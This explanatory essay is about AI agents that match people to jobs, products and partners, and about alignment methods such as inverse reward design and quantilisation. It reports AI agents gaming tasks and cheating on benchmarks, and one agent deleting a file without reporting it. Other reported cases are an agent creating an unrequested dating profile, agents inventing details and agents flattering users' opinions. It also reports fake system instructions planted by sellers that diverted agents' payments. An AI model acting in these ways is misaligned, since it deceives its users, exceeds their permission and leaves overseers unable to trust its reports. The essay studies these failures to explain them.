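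Grok 4 gamed its instructions most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. To look for a cause, the researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which are closer to matching. Some of the increase reflects greater competence, because a few of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them before this training. Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate slightly overall, though it lowered the rate in at least one setting for every model.

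Those models date from 2025. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents in ten task categories, including mathematics, office work and software engineering. Most of the tasks contain a planted opportunity to cheat, usually a clue to where someone else's answer is stored. Averaged over the categories, scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The same agent could behave very differently across tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheated in every run of the office task but in only 2 percent of the board games.

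The original instructions mostly leave the expectation of honest work implicit, as people usually do. The researchers also tried adding an explicit reminder, with these average scores:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 37% | 46% | 47% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 80% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 59% | 17% | 13% | 3% |

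One sentence of instruction nearly solved the problem for GPT-6 Astra but did little for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around a model can matter as much as the instructions. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its maker's software and 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative (excluding one category that used neither). A job site that builds an agent on another company's model therefore cannot assume that the model's published cheating rate will apply to its product.

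In several CheatBench tasks, an agent could not pass by working honestly. For example, one checker rejects the correct number of jigsaw pieces, and another accepts a piece of writing only if it is almost identical to another candidate's. The scores therefore probably overstate how often agents cheat on tasks they can do. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

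The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The request had not mentioned that team, and the agent did not report the deletion.

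GPT-6 Astra scored 47 percent on CheatBench, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent on this test. The difference could be due to a better model, an easier test or both. Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on both tests.

Most of these tests concern coding and office tasks, so applying them to matching is an inference, though a reasonable one where the circumstances are similar. Many of the tests set a target that cannot be reached honestly and check only the form of the answer. A job search can easily have both features. The French employment service's strict exclusions left some job seekers with no vacancies, and an agent required to return ten for each of them could comply only by bending the criteria or misdescribing the jobs. But the percentages from the tests don't carry over to matching, so the 62.8 percent figure doesn't predict what share of its vacancies an agent would invent.

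### What shopping agents do with an open request

Experiments with buying and selling give more direct evidence. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. When the request specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the newest models they tested almost never chose the wrong one.

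The models did worse under the standard instructions, which left the choice open by asking for a good product for someone who had given no particular requirements. In some trials where the products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the higher-rated one about 15 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 percent. When the only difference was a slightly lower price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9 percent of the time.

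The researchers then varied positions, labels, prices and ratings at random to estimate how much each affected the choice. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The first three rows are their figures, and the last applies the same formula to their estimates for position.

| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
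|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. The models also tended to choose from different columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from the bottom row before an update and from the top row after it. Two people who send the same request to different agents, or to the same agent a month apart, may therefore get different products for reasons unrelated to what they want.

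These agents treated stated criteria as reliable hard filters and relied partly on their own tendencies where users stated none. An agent will probably respect Odile's hours if she mentions them. Otherwise, it may infer them from the mention of her son or pick the post at the top of the page. The agents' strong response to the "Overall Pick" label also suggests that an agent would trust a job site's "92% match" badge, much as OkCupid's members trusted their match percentages.

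Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, even when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data. Telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, although some position bias remained. Users may therefore get more from telling an agent what matters to them than from warning it about its biases.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. In three-quarters of the product-model pairs, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but the largest gain was almost 24 points. An employer could try the same with a job advertisement, and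 the agent's user would see only the result.

### Markets with agents on both sides

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University describe a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's benefit is

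value of having the need met × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. A customer who values a suitable meal at $20 gains $11 from one that costs $9, but loses $9 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

Conversation between agents helped because the businesses' listings did not show everything a customer needed to know, so the customer's agent had to ask. The agents based on commercial models did better overall than a rule that bought the cheapest order with the right items but ignored the other features. When each agent received the three best-matching businesses instead of having to search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. An agent that asks employers about working hours might help Odile in a similar way.

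When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. In the calculations above for a job board that sorts by score, a longer list usually helped, though the benefit grew slowly. But sorting compares every option, whereas most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found. The researchers suspect that the extra results led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer.

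The agents' strongest bias was towards the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it can cost the user money when prices differ. If three contractors can all do a job and their prices are spread evenly between €800 and €1,200, the first to reply will charge €1,000 on average, and the cheapest €900. The agents' instructions were to find the lowest price among businesses that met every requirement, so they failed to follow them when they stopped early.

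An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer does not search for the highest score on the stated criteria, so it is less likely to find an extreme option that scores well because it is terrible in some way the user didn't mention. But the match then depends on who replies fastest, and employers would gain more from answering agents within seconds than from improving the job.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to deceive the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A single advertisement could thus divert an agent that had otherwise followed its user's criteria faithfully.

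### Agents trading for real people

Magentic Marketplace used imaginary customers, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed every participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants generally considered the deals fair. Forty-six percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service, although they were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues.

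Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

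People did not seem to notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time, though the survey cannot rule out a small difference in satisfaction. The results suggest that users' approval is a poor test of how well an agent negotiates, because users don't see the deals that a better agent would have made.

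The model mattered more than participants' instructions on how to bargain. Participants who told their agents to negotiate aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the instructions had no detectable effect on prices.

One agent judged its user's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, because it did not know what he owned. This is a new form of Odile's problem. Users can state any fact in a conversation, but they still have to mention it, and few people would think to say that they don't want a duplicate of something they own.

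### AI matchmakers

Dating services such as Known now interview their members instead of giving them a form. An interviewer can ask about a vague answer, so someone who says she wants an "ambitious" partner can explain whether she means one who works long hours or just one who has plans. That should help people who know what they want but cannot express it in tick boxes. It helps less when people are mistaken about what they want, because they can give an interviewer the same mistaken answers they would put on a form.

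A company's success figures cannot show how much an interview adds. Suppose a service announces that half of its introductions lead to a date, compared with a fifth on an ordinary site. People who sit through a long interview are probably keener to meet someone, and would go on more dates however the service chose their partners. To measure the benefit, the service would have to interview everyone, pair a random half using the interviews and the other half using only a standard form, and compare the results. It should also ask people afterwards whether they liked each other, since a date is only a proxy for that.

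An agent that advises on matches may also tell members what they want to hear. In one CheatBench test, agents estimated the probability of an uncertain event with and without knowing the user's opinion or financial interest. Knowing it shifted their estimates towards the user's position by 9 to 35 percent of the available distance, depending on the model. The questions were not about relationships, but a member who tells an agent she has a good feeling about someone still should not treat its agreement as a second opinion.

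Agents can also go beyond what their owners asked for. In 2026, one reportedly made a dating profile that its owner had not requested. One incident doesn't show how common this is, but a form cannot fail in this way because it cannot sign anyone up for anything. A dating profile normally tells other people that its owner is looking for a partner, so anyone who replies to an unrequested one is wasting their time. The contents may be unreliable too. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog mentioned moving into a new home, one of several details it had made up. That was harmless there, but on a dating profile it would be a false statement about a real person.

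### Asking before searching

The simplest repair is for the agent to ask a question. Let q be the chance that the answer will change its choice, L the loss it would prevent by changing it, and c the cost of answering. The question is worthwhile if

q × L > c.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that Odile's answer about working hours would change which post the agent recommends, and that pursuing the wrong post would waste ten hours on an application and interviews. Asking her then saves two hours on average, and she can answer in less than a minute. A question about a minor detail, such as the colour of a stapler, may not be worth the interruption.

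An agent should often search once before asking its user a question. If every suitable job has office hours, asking which hours the user prefers cannot change the choice, but if the best two jobs differ mainly in their hours, the agent knows to ask about them. Neither Magentic Marketplace nor Project Deal let agents consult their users once trading had begun, so these trials cannot show how much such questions would have helped.

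An agent can also restate the goal and ask for approval before it acts. A useful restatement separates what the user said from what the agent has assumed. For Odile, the agent might list the pay and the commute as her conditions, then say it has assumed that she must leave work by four and would accept a temporary contract. She can correct the second assumption in a few words. For the buyer who asked for a laptop with good battery life, the agent would state the number of hours it had assumed. A restatement that only rewords the request does not help, because the user will approve it without learning what the agent has added.

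Stating the goal explicitly helps, but does not fully solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on simple grid games, including a version of the boat race. One model scored −9 on the designers' hidden measure of real progress when its instructions did not mention the aim of the game, and 22 when it was instructed to complete laps. A reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without being told the aim. Without the lap instruction, the first model had also done badly on the reward it could see, so some of its improvement came from understanding the game better rather than from giving up a loophole.

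The user should also give the agent permission to fail. In the data-entry setting of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, telling models to skip any task they could not complete cut the rate of gaming to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. This worked less well for coding problems with a faulty test. Odile loses nothing by asking for "up to ten posts, and fewer if fewer fit", and the wording removes the reason to pad the list.

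Explicit prohibitions can also work. In the sales setting, forbidding each kind of invalid sale brought gaming close to zero. But the researchers knew in advance which loopholes to close, and they point out that users generally will not.

### Limits and confirmation

Because agents do not always follow instructions, the most important limits should be enforced outside the model. A payment service can refuse any purchase over €50. It also needs a limit on total spending, or an agent could make twenty purchases of €49. One of the smaller models in Magentic Marketplace bought excessively, without any clear basis for its choices.

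Limits on actions matter more than limits on spending when the match is a job or a partner, because a bad application costs no money. Odile could let her agent search, compare and draft freely, but require her approval before it creates an account, contacts anyone in her name or accepts an offer. The rule on accounts would have prevented the unrequested dating profile. The rule on contact would also stop the agent from asking employers about their hours without her approval, so a reasonable compromise would be to let it send factual questions that do not reveal who she is.

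The last safeguard is to have the user confirm before the agent commits, which would have let the snowboard's owner reject the second one at a glance. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people rather than replace them, particularly in high-stakes transactions. Anthropic says that the lack of human approval in Project Deal does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in practice.

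Confirmation works much less well against errors the user cannot see. The people Haiku represented would probably have approved their deals, since they later considered them fair. A request for approval should therefore show what the agent compared. The customer of the €1,000 contractor would learn more from seeing that two other contractors had not yet replied than from reading about the first one's merits.

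Too many requests for approval can also make users stop reading them. If an agent asks about every purchase and 99 in 100 are fine, this will happen soon. It makes sense to require confirmation only for steps that are expensive or hard to undo, and to let the agent buy toilet paper within its budget. Before applying for a post, Odile's agent could show her the letter it has drafted, the next-best vacancy and whether the employer has confirmed the hours or the agent has only assumed them.

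## Treating stated criteria as evidence of what the user wants

An agent that lists its assumptions for Odile to approve already treats her request as incomplete. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed more generally that a system should treat a stated objective as evidence about the goal, to be weighed with other evidence, rather than as the goal itself.

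### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people write objectives with certain situations in mind. In its example, a designer expects her robot to cross only dirt and grass, and rewards it for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The reward doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into lava.

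"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that considers which true goals could have led its designer to write a particular reward for a world of dirt and grass. A goal that includes avoiding lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores lava, because both lead to the same routes on a map without lava. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and goes around it.

In a matching system, the user's criteria take the place of the reward. Let c be the criteria she entered, M the options she had in mind, and g a goal she might really have. Write V(c, g, M) for how much she would value the option that a literal search of M would return, if g were her goal. The method assumes that people tend to choose criteria that would serve them well among the options they have in mind:

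P(c | g, M) = exp(β × V(c, g, M)) / Z(g, M).

This is the probability that someone with goal g would enter c. The number β expresses how good the system assumes people are at choosing criteria. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the best. Z(g, M) adds up the exponential for every set of criteria she could have entered, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

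P(g | c, M) ∝ P(g) × P(c | g, M).

Here P(g) is the prior, the probability the system gave to goal g before she entered anything, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

### A night-shift vacancy

Suppose the job site adds an optional box for "daytime hours only", and Odile leaves it blank. The site's model includes two possible goals, that her hours don't matter or that she needs to work in the daytime, and it assigns the second a prior of 30 percent.

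Every payroll office Odile has known closes by five. Among the vacancies she has in mind, a literal search returns the same office post whether or not she ticks the box, and she would value that post at 7 out of 10 under either goal. With β at 0.5, the probability of a blank box is e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^3.5), or one half, under both goals. The blank box is therefore no evidence of which goal she has, and the probability of the daytime goal stays at 30 percent.

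This uncertainty makes no difference until a hospital advertises a payroll post on the night shift, with better pay and a shorter commute.

| Vacancy | Value if hours don't matter | Value if she needs daytime hours | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office post | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Night-shift post | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |

When a job seeker leaves a box blank, a literal search interprets the blank as having no preference and ranks a night-shift post first. A site that uses inverse reward design recommends an office post instead, because it treats the stated criteria as evidence of what the user wants.

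The same form would lead to the opposite recommendation if Odile had seen the night-shift post before she filled it in. Leaving the box blank would have brought her that post, and ticking it would have brought her the office post. Someone indifferent to hours would then leave it blank with a probability of 73 percent, and someone who needs daytime hours with a probability of 3 percent. A blank box therefore lowers the probability that Odile needs daytime hours from 30 to 1.7 percent. This raises the expected value of the night-shift post to 8.8, so the site recommends it.

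Averaging over goals does not always produce caution. If the prior for the daytime goal were 10 percent, the night-shift post would have an expected value of 8.1 and rank first, even though Odile had never considered night work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, in which their robot samples possible goals and picks the plan whose worst result across the sample is best. The office post then wins whenever the sample includes the daytime goal. But they concede that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a job site using this rule might likewise reject a home-based payroll post that Odile had never considered but would love.

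"Inverse Reward Design" describes a method that treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In tests on small simulated maps, a robot using the method avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings, the robot headed for the target that both recognised. On a job site, the title and duties of a post usually agree in the same way. If a call centre advertised for a "payroll clerk" to answer phones, the method would favour other posts where both the title and the duties fitted the user's search.

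It did much worse when other software had already classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava was then labelled as one of these familiar types. A site that reduces each job advertisement to a few fixed fields may hide a night shift in the same way.

The method also requires knowing which options the user had in mind, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) suggests a way to find out. Designers write a separate reward for each of several situations, and the software combines these as separate observations. A job site could show Odile three small sets of real vacancies and ask what she would look for in each. If one set included a night shift, she would probably tick the box.

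Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation for a robot, which has to plan a route for every reward the designer might have written, but a job board only has to sort its vacancies again. Some recommenders already use similar reasoning. *Where and What* (2026) describes a conversational recommender that estimates, for each item, how likely the user would be to say what she said if she wanted that item. It then passes along the most probable items, whereas inverse reward design would also guard against less probable interpretations of her words.

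### A game in which both sides want the same thing

Inverse reward design interprets criteria that someone has already written. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a continuing exchange as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so both benefit when she teaches the robot her goal and the robot tries to learn it. Later researchers often call this an assistance game.

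In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would do best to make two paperclips. But if the robot saw this, knew only that she preferred paperclips, and considered all such preferences equally likely, it would make 90 more, for a combined value of 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own items are worth 0.04 less than two paperclips would be, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

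A job seeker could teach a site in a similar way. Odile might open a listing for a badly paid job with office hours, which she doesn't intend to take, to show that hours matter to her. This works only if the site interprets her click as a deliberate signal about hours. If it treats the click as ordinary browsing, it may infer that she doesn't mind low pay.

Finding the best strategies for both players is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee for repeated games. In the long run, the players get at least about 63 percent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about computation. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed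 learning procedure, which few job seekers would do.

In practice, an assistant can be useful without such a guarantee. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it what the finished house should look like. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones.

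Every player's progress in a building game is far easier to see than what users want from a job site. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) is closer to matching because it infers a reward from people's past interactions with a recommender. It treats those interactions as demonstrations of what people like and does not model users as trying to teach the system. Its task is to predict the next item a user will respond to well. Success at this task shows that it can predict behaviour, which it could do without having found the user's goal.

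### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

A cautious system that never asks would keep Odile away from the night-shift post even if she would enjoy it. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask a question is a simple case of the value of information, which compares the best choice after hearing the answer with the best choice now:

value of asking = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now.

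As before, the question is worthwhile if this exceeds the cost of answering it.

If the daytime goal has a probability of 30 percent, the best choice without asking is the office post, worth 7. If the site asks whether Odile would work nights, there is a 70 percent chance that she says yes and gets a post worth 9. Otherwise, she gets the office post. The expected value is 8.4, so asking adds 1.4. In the version where she had already seen the night-shift post, asking adds only 0.12, and the site should probably not bother her.

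Recommender researchers have long used this criterion, as *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) explains. A film recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) picks the question with the highest expected value and can stop once no question would improve its suggestion. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by how much their answers should reveal, and found that these questions led to better-rated film recommendations for 200 simulated users.

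Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used the criterion with language models on tasks that included choosing flights and shopping from deliberately vague requests. It matched or beat the best alternative rule in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. When each question carried a very large penalty, however, it did worse in a guessing game than an agent that never asked any (−0.96 against 0), probably because it overestimated how useful the answers would be. The researchers also assumed that every question burdens the user equally, but a job seeker is likely to find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

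It can be better to act without asking first if the user can easily correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines assistance games with reasoning about the value of asking, and allows for such corrections. Odile needs only a glance to dismiss an unsuitable vacancy, so a site can often show it to her without asking. An application sent in her name is harder to take back. In household tasks without such corrections, the paper's agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions as that model.

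Those users were simulated, and real people are less forthcoming. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had agents plan deliveries, staff rotas and similar tasks for someone who knew facts missing from the records. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, an ordinary simulated user omitted the fact needed to correct it in 7 percent of replies, compared with 43 percent for the 19 human participants. A site that relies on Odile to explain what was wrong with a vacancy may therefore learn much less than simulations suggest.

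Tang and colleagues also found that models choose questions poorly without such a method. With a simulated user adjusted to behave more like a person, four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that made no difference.

### Choosing at random among good options

Some methods limit the damage from a bad score without trying to work out what the user meant. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such method, Jessica Taylor's quantilisation. The system starts from a base distribution, which is a reasonably safe way of picking options at random. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent of that distribution.

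Picking at random from the top 10 percent of options makes any option at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm can be at most ten times as high. If one vacancy in 500 is a fraud, this method will pick a fraud at most 2 percent of the time, while a search for the highest score could pick one every time.

The table applies this to three earlier examples, using all vacancies on file as the base distribution. As before, a vacancy picked at random has an expected value of 0 in the first two rows and −0.25 in the last.

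| Example | Expected value of the top-scoring vacancy | Expected value of a random pick from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vacancies, correlation of 0.3 between score and value | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| The same, with one salary in 500 typed wrongly | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 516,776 vacancies, value falling at the highest scores | −0.89 | 0.94 |

Quantilisation gives up almost half the benefit when the score is sound, but avoids most of the loss when the score fails for the highest-scoring options. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often scores fail in this way.

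*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee suits cases where the features missing from the score can do great harm but only limited good. In the opposite case, either copying ordinary choices or maximising the score offers a better guarantee. In tests on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilisers beat systems that maximised the score. Compared with imitation of human players, they did clearly better in only one test and somewhat worse in the other two.

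*Embedded Agency* raises the more basic problem of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. The operator also has to choose how selective to be. Narrowing the pick from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent will usually seem to improve results, until the system suddenly fails. The protection also weakens over several steps. If an agent quantilises at 10 percent three times, to choose a vacancy, write the application and negotiate terms, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

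A gentler variant samples from all the options but makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in an experiment where the highest scores were unreliable, this gave better actual results than always taking the top-scoring option. Neither this experiment nor Carey's involved a recommender. Sampling would create a further problem there, because two people with identical forms would see different jobs and might reasonably ask why.

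### A shortlist that covers several readings

A site that shows several options doesn't have to bet on one reading of a request. If the user will choose the best item on the list, the value of the list is

value of a list = Σ P(g) × (value under g of the best item on the list),

where the sum runs over all her possible goals.

Suppose the site can show Odile two posts, chosen from two office posts and two night-shift posts. The office posts are worth 7 and 6.8 whether or not hours matter to her. The night-shift posts are worth 9 and 8.8 if hours don't matter, which has a probability of 0.7, and nothing if they do. Ranking each post by its own expected value fills the list with office posts, the better of which is worth 7. Showing the best post of each kind has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7, or 8.4, because Odile can pick the night-shift post if she doesn't mind the hours and the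 office post if she does. She does as well as she would if the site had asked her about nights.

Each extra advertisement takes up a place on the list and takes time to read. The method assumes that Odile can recognise the better post, so it fails if neither advertisement mentions hours. It also wastes space on very unlikely interpretations. When the daytime goal has a probability of 1.7 percent, adding an office post to a night-shift post is worth only 0.12.

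A site can build such a list one item at a time, always adding the item that most increases the whole list's value. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that if people choose without error, a list built this way has at least about 63 percent of the value of the best possible list. The paper is about how people can overturn an unfavourable automated decision, so it supports the method but doesn't test it on a job board or a dating site.

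Covering several readings is different from choosing one option that is tolerable under all of them. In an example from *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), half of a recommender's users like one category of item 95 percent of the time, and the other half like it 10 percent of the time. Both halves like another category about 80 percent of the time. If people leave after the first item they dislike, always recommending the safe category gets an average of 4 liked items per user, and always recommending the divisive one gets about 9.6. But with the divisive category, one half likes 19 items on average, while the other half leaves almost immediately. Offering one item from each category at the start would help the recommender learn which half a user belongs to.

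### When the inference is wrong

In the night-shift example, the blank box gave no evidence, so the recommendation depended entirely on the prior. The system recommends the office post if the prior for the daytime goal is above 22 percent and the night-shift post if it is below. A site could estimate the prior by asking earlier job seekers whether they regretted taking night work. But an accurate average can still be wrong for Odile, and some people would object to any system that overrides what they asked for.

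A goal missing from the system's candidates is a greater problem. If no candidate goal includes working hours, the site can't infer that they matter, however much evidence it has. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to propose possible goals in words, which should give a wider range than a fixed list. They acknowledge that there may be no trustworthy prior over such goals, or reliable estimate of how someone with each goal would reply.

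A wrong model of the user can produce worse recommendations than no model. Suppose the site assumes that Odile knew about night-shift posts when she had never heard of one. It then lowers the probability of the daytime goal from 30 to 1.7 percent, recommends the night-shift post and has little reason to ask her. If it had ignored the blank box, it would have kept the 30 percent prior and recommended the office post. The error grows with β, the skill the site assumes she has, and doubling β to 1 cuts the probability of the daytime goal to 0.04 percent.

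Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assume people play almost optimally predicted real players' actions poorly. Their assistant used a model that combined planning with recordings of real play. People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of someone who watches films partly to discover their taste, so their early choices are a poor guide to it.

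More data on behaviour would not be enough to correct the model, because of the inversion problem. Gorman and Armstrong cite a proof that behaviour alone does not determine both what people value and how they depart from rational choice, so a designer also has to assume what counts as a mistake.

Finally, an inferred goal is still a proxy. Both of Odile's candidate goals leave out workload, so an agent that could negotiate terms would be free to let it grow, as the theorem on omitted attributes predicts. Even a fairly good proxy can fail when it is optimised strongly. In a small worked model from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), stronger optimisation of a proxy first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. Limiting the optimisation helped with that proxy but not with another, whose errors affected outputs close to the starting point. With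 the second proxy, even a tightly limited method ended with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

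## The case for taking stated criteria at their word

If a site's model of Odile is wrong, its inferences can give her worse matches than her own form would have. This is one reason for a matching system to do exactly what its users ask, even when they are probably mistaken. The most developed argument comes from the schemes that assign students to schools and new doctors to hospitals, where applicants can safely list their true preferences only because the software follows their lists exactly.

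### Deferred acceptance

Many of these schemes use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants rank schools, and schools rank applicants by priority, for example by exam results. Everyone first applies to their top choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. It can still drop someone it has kept if an applicant with higher priority applies later. Acceptances become final only when there are no more rejections.

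Suppose three schools have one place each. Ines and Marc both list Hill, then Lake, then Park, while Tariq lists Lake, then Hill, then Park. Hill gives priority to Tariq, then Marc, then Ines. Lake gives priority to Ines, then Tariq, then Marc. Park's priority order makes no difference here.

| Step | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines and Marc to Hill, Tariq to Lake | Hill keeps Marc and rejects Ines; Lake keeps Tariq |
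| 2 | Ines to Lake | Lake keeps Ines and rejects Tariq |
| 3 | Tariq to Hill | Hill keeps Tariq and rejects Marc |
| 4 | Marc to Lake | Lake keeps Ines and rejects Marc |
| 5 | Marc to Park | Park keeps Marc |

Now suppose Tariq had worried that Hill was too popular and ranked it below Park. Lake would still have rejected him at step 2, but he would then have gone to Park instead of Hill, his real second choice, and Marc would have kept Hill.

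No other list could have got Tariq a better school. The other applicants' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools would take him, in this case Hill and Park. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues call this set his menu (*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, 2024). His list cannot change the menu, and the procedure gives him the school on it that he ranked highest, so an honest list is at least as good as any other. Economists call this property strategy-proofness.

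Under an older rule, immediate acceptance, an applicant's own list does change her menu, because schools fill their places permanently at each step. Hill takes Marc and Lake takes Tariq in the first step. Ines ends up at Park, although she had the highest priority at Lake and would have got in by listing it first. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that such rules lead to widespread strategic listing, often at the expense of less informed applicants. It adds that when a high share of students get their top-listed school, officials often mistake this for real satisfaction. If Ines learns to list Lake first, two of the three applicants still get their top-listed school, but Lake is really Ines's second choice.

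Families also can't safely rank schools honestly if the operator treats their lists only as evidence of what they want, as inverse reward design would. Suppose the operator notices that students who live far from Hill often leave within a year, and moves Hill to the bottom of such students' lists. Tariq lives far away, so he gets Park instead. Families who hear about this will have a reason to give a false address or leave Park off the list, and the operator will then base its next inference on worse data.

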